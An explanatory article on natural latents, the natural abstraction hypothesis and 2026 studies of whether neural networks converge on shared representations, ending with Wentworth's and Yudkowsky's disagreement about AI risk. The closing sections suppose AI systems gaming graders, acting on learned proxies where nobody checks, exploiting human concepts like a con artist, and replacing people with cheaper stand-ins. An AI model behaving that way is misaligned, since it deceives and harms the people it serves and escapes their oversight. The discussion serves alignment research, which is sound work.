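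The proven bound also gets worse as the number of separate observations increases. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping them. For 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias, they treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another, because a single roll reveals very little about the bias.

An earlier version of the theory used a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. In a post introducing *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that this version gave weaker guarantees and added an awkward caveat to every result. They have since proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, as defined here, also exists.

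### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the empirical claim that most human concepts are roughly natural latents, and that capable AI systems will learn them too. The theorem would be true even if no human concept were a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect different models to share variables. A system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that is sufficient for its task, as someone predicting the next 500 flips of a coin would remember its bias rather than every past flip. And a system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing or faulty will tend to rely on variables it can recover from several places. They also point out that babies learn words like "dog" from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do unless they had already narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing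 the word.

These are reasons to expect some overlap between people's concepts and a machine's. How much overlap there is has to be measured.

### Do different networks learn the same representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea that visible objects are shadows of ideal forms.

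Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 others that a vision model represents as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the 10 the two lists shared:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models. The overlap increased as the language models became more capable.

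Follow-up studies in 2026 disagree about what this shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can look more alike by chance. This particularly affects *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which lists the similarity of every pair of items in each model and compares the two lists. With a fixed number of items, the CKA score of two unrelated models rises as their representations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which can raise the scores of deeper models by chance because they have more pairs to choose from.

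Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputing the score. They then rescaled the real score so that anything typical of shuffled data counts as zero. If a pair of models scored 0.4 and the threshold from shuffling was 0.3, the corrected score would be (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

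In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours match closely. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. In that setting, one vision model and one language model had an overlap of 0.135, or 1.35 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. The overlap between two image models, or between two text models, remained stable.

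Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. The researchers conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the trend towards closer agreement in more capable models levels off for recent language models.

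Another way to compare two models is to link all the items in each into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then count the links the two networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether agreement extends beyond close neighbours. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. The trend flattened when the shared links also had to match in length.

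*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of measure. About 88 per cent of the shared links found by You and colleagues' measure join an item to its single nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour test. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the size of the collection, because the 10 nearest items are much closer together in a larger collection. Overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

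Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They trace this reversal to correcting the best score among many layers. When they instead compared fixed layers at the middle or end of each network, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore consider convergence on the overall arrangement an open question.

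There is good evidence that different models agree on broad categories, but only weak evidence that they share a single representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models may share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, and warns that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

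None of these studies tests for natural latents directly, since overlap measures neither mediation nor redundancy. The models' failure to agree on details isn't strong evidence against natural latents. If a caption never mentions a car's pose, the pose can't be recovered from both the picture and the caption, so the theory gives no reason to expect a language model to represent it. The models' agreement on broad categories is also limited evidence for natural latents. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both models learned from data already organised by human concepts.

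The hypothesis also requires models' representations to match people's, not just one another's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing this with brain recordings. If models approach a representation that brains share, whatever makes models more alike, such as size and competence, should also bring them closer to brain activity. Networks trained on people's similarity judgements can't provide this evidence, because they were trained to match people's judgements.

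### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone, wrote in a 2022 essay that an AI system's thoughts would probably be "utterly alien" to people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to find the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

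If the hypothesis is false, Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe is reasonable. In that case, designers couldn't reliably express human goals or instructions in an AI system's terms. A system that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. Tools for reading the system's internal state would pick up only rough correlations. If the hypothesis is true, all of these approaches could still work. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view, that the hypothesis is false, a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

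Yudkowsky's reply is more moderate than his earlier essay. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences from human concepts in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine that experiences nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", or it might have several related concepts with different boundaries. He considers human values heavily reflective.

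Most of the evidence on convergence comes from models of pictures and sentences, and it concerns the part of this range where Yudkowsky expects the least trouble. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored convergence in models that predict the effects of actions.

One commenter answers that values should be learnable because they help to predict people. Representing what people are trying to achieve, including the ideals they fail to live up to, would be an efficient way for a system to predict what they will do. For example, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make.

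This is a good argument that a capable system would represent *something* about fairness or dignity. Whether that would be a natural latent depends on how people's judgements behave. Suppose Alice gives her opinion on 1,000 disputes. If either half of her opinions reveals her idea of fairness, and that idea explains everything the halves have in common, then it is natural in the same way as the coin's bias. But she may decide many cases by unrelated details, in which case no compact variable would be enough. Even if her idea of fairness is natural over her own judgements, it could be quite different from her neighbour's. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* treats the equivalent question about goodness as open.

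An advanced system might also have better concepts than humans do and not need the human ones. Wentworth gives the extreme example of an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It simulates people, but it never reasons in terms of people, companies or agreements. Someone would have to specify any instruction to it in terms of quantum fields.

This example shows how weak the theorem is. The state of the fields determines the temperature of a gas and probably everything else that people have words for, so people's concepts are functions of the system's variables, as the theorem requires. But the functions are too long for anyone to write down. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore has to be stronger than the theorem and require that these functions also be reasonably short.

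Several commenters think the system could do the translating itself. If its owner tells it to improve a company in a way she would accept, it can predict what she would call "the company" and what she would say about each plan. Wentworth replies that a system very good at exams might do best by predicting which answer the grader will mark as correct, without considering what the question means. Another commenter adds that predicting a real person's reactions works only while there is a person to predict. Once the system acts where nobody is checking, "what she would accept" refers to whatever stand-in it learned in training, which is the same danger as with the human simulator in the vault.

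Another objection is that a completely alien system would be harmless for a long time, because it couldn't learn from human books and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. A system that could understand human science, on this view, could also understand human values. The objection is somewhat persuasive for systems that depend on human text, but it fails for the quantum-field simulator, which wouldn't need the books.

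Even a perfect shared concept might play no part in what an agent pursues. A con artist can understand trust very well and use that understanding only to exploit it. The commenter who expects AI systems to represent human values sees no reason why those systems would adopt those values by default. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at a chosen goal, even if a short translation of that goal exists. He guesses that more of the disagreement is about this.

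Wentworth doesn't think he and Yudkowsky disagree about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either. In "retargeting the search", one of the techniques he has in mind, researchers would locate the part of a network that searches for plans, locate its representation of the goal they want, and connect the two directly. This would require the network to have a distinct search process that people can find and a concept of the goal that stays accurate when the search optimises for it.
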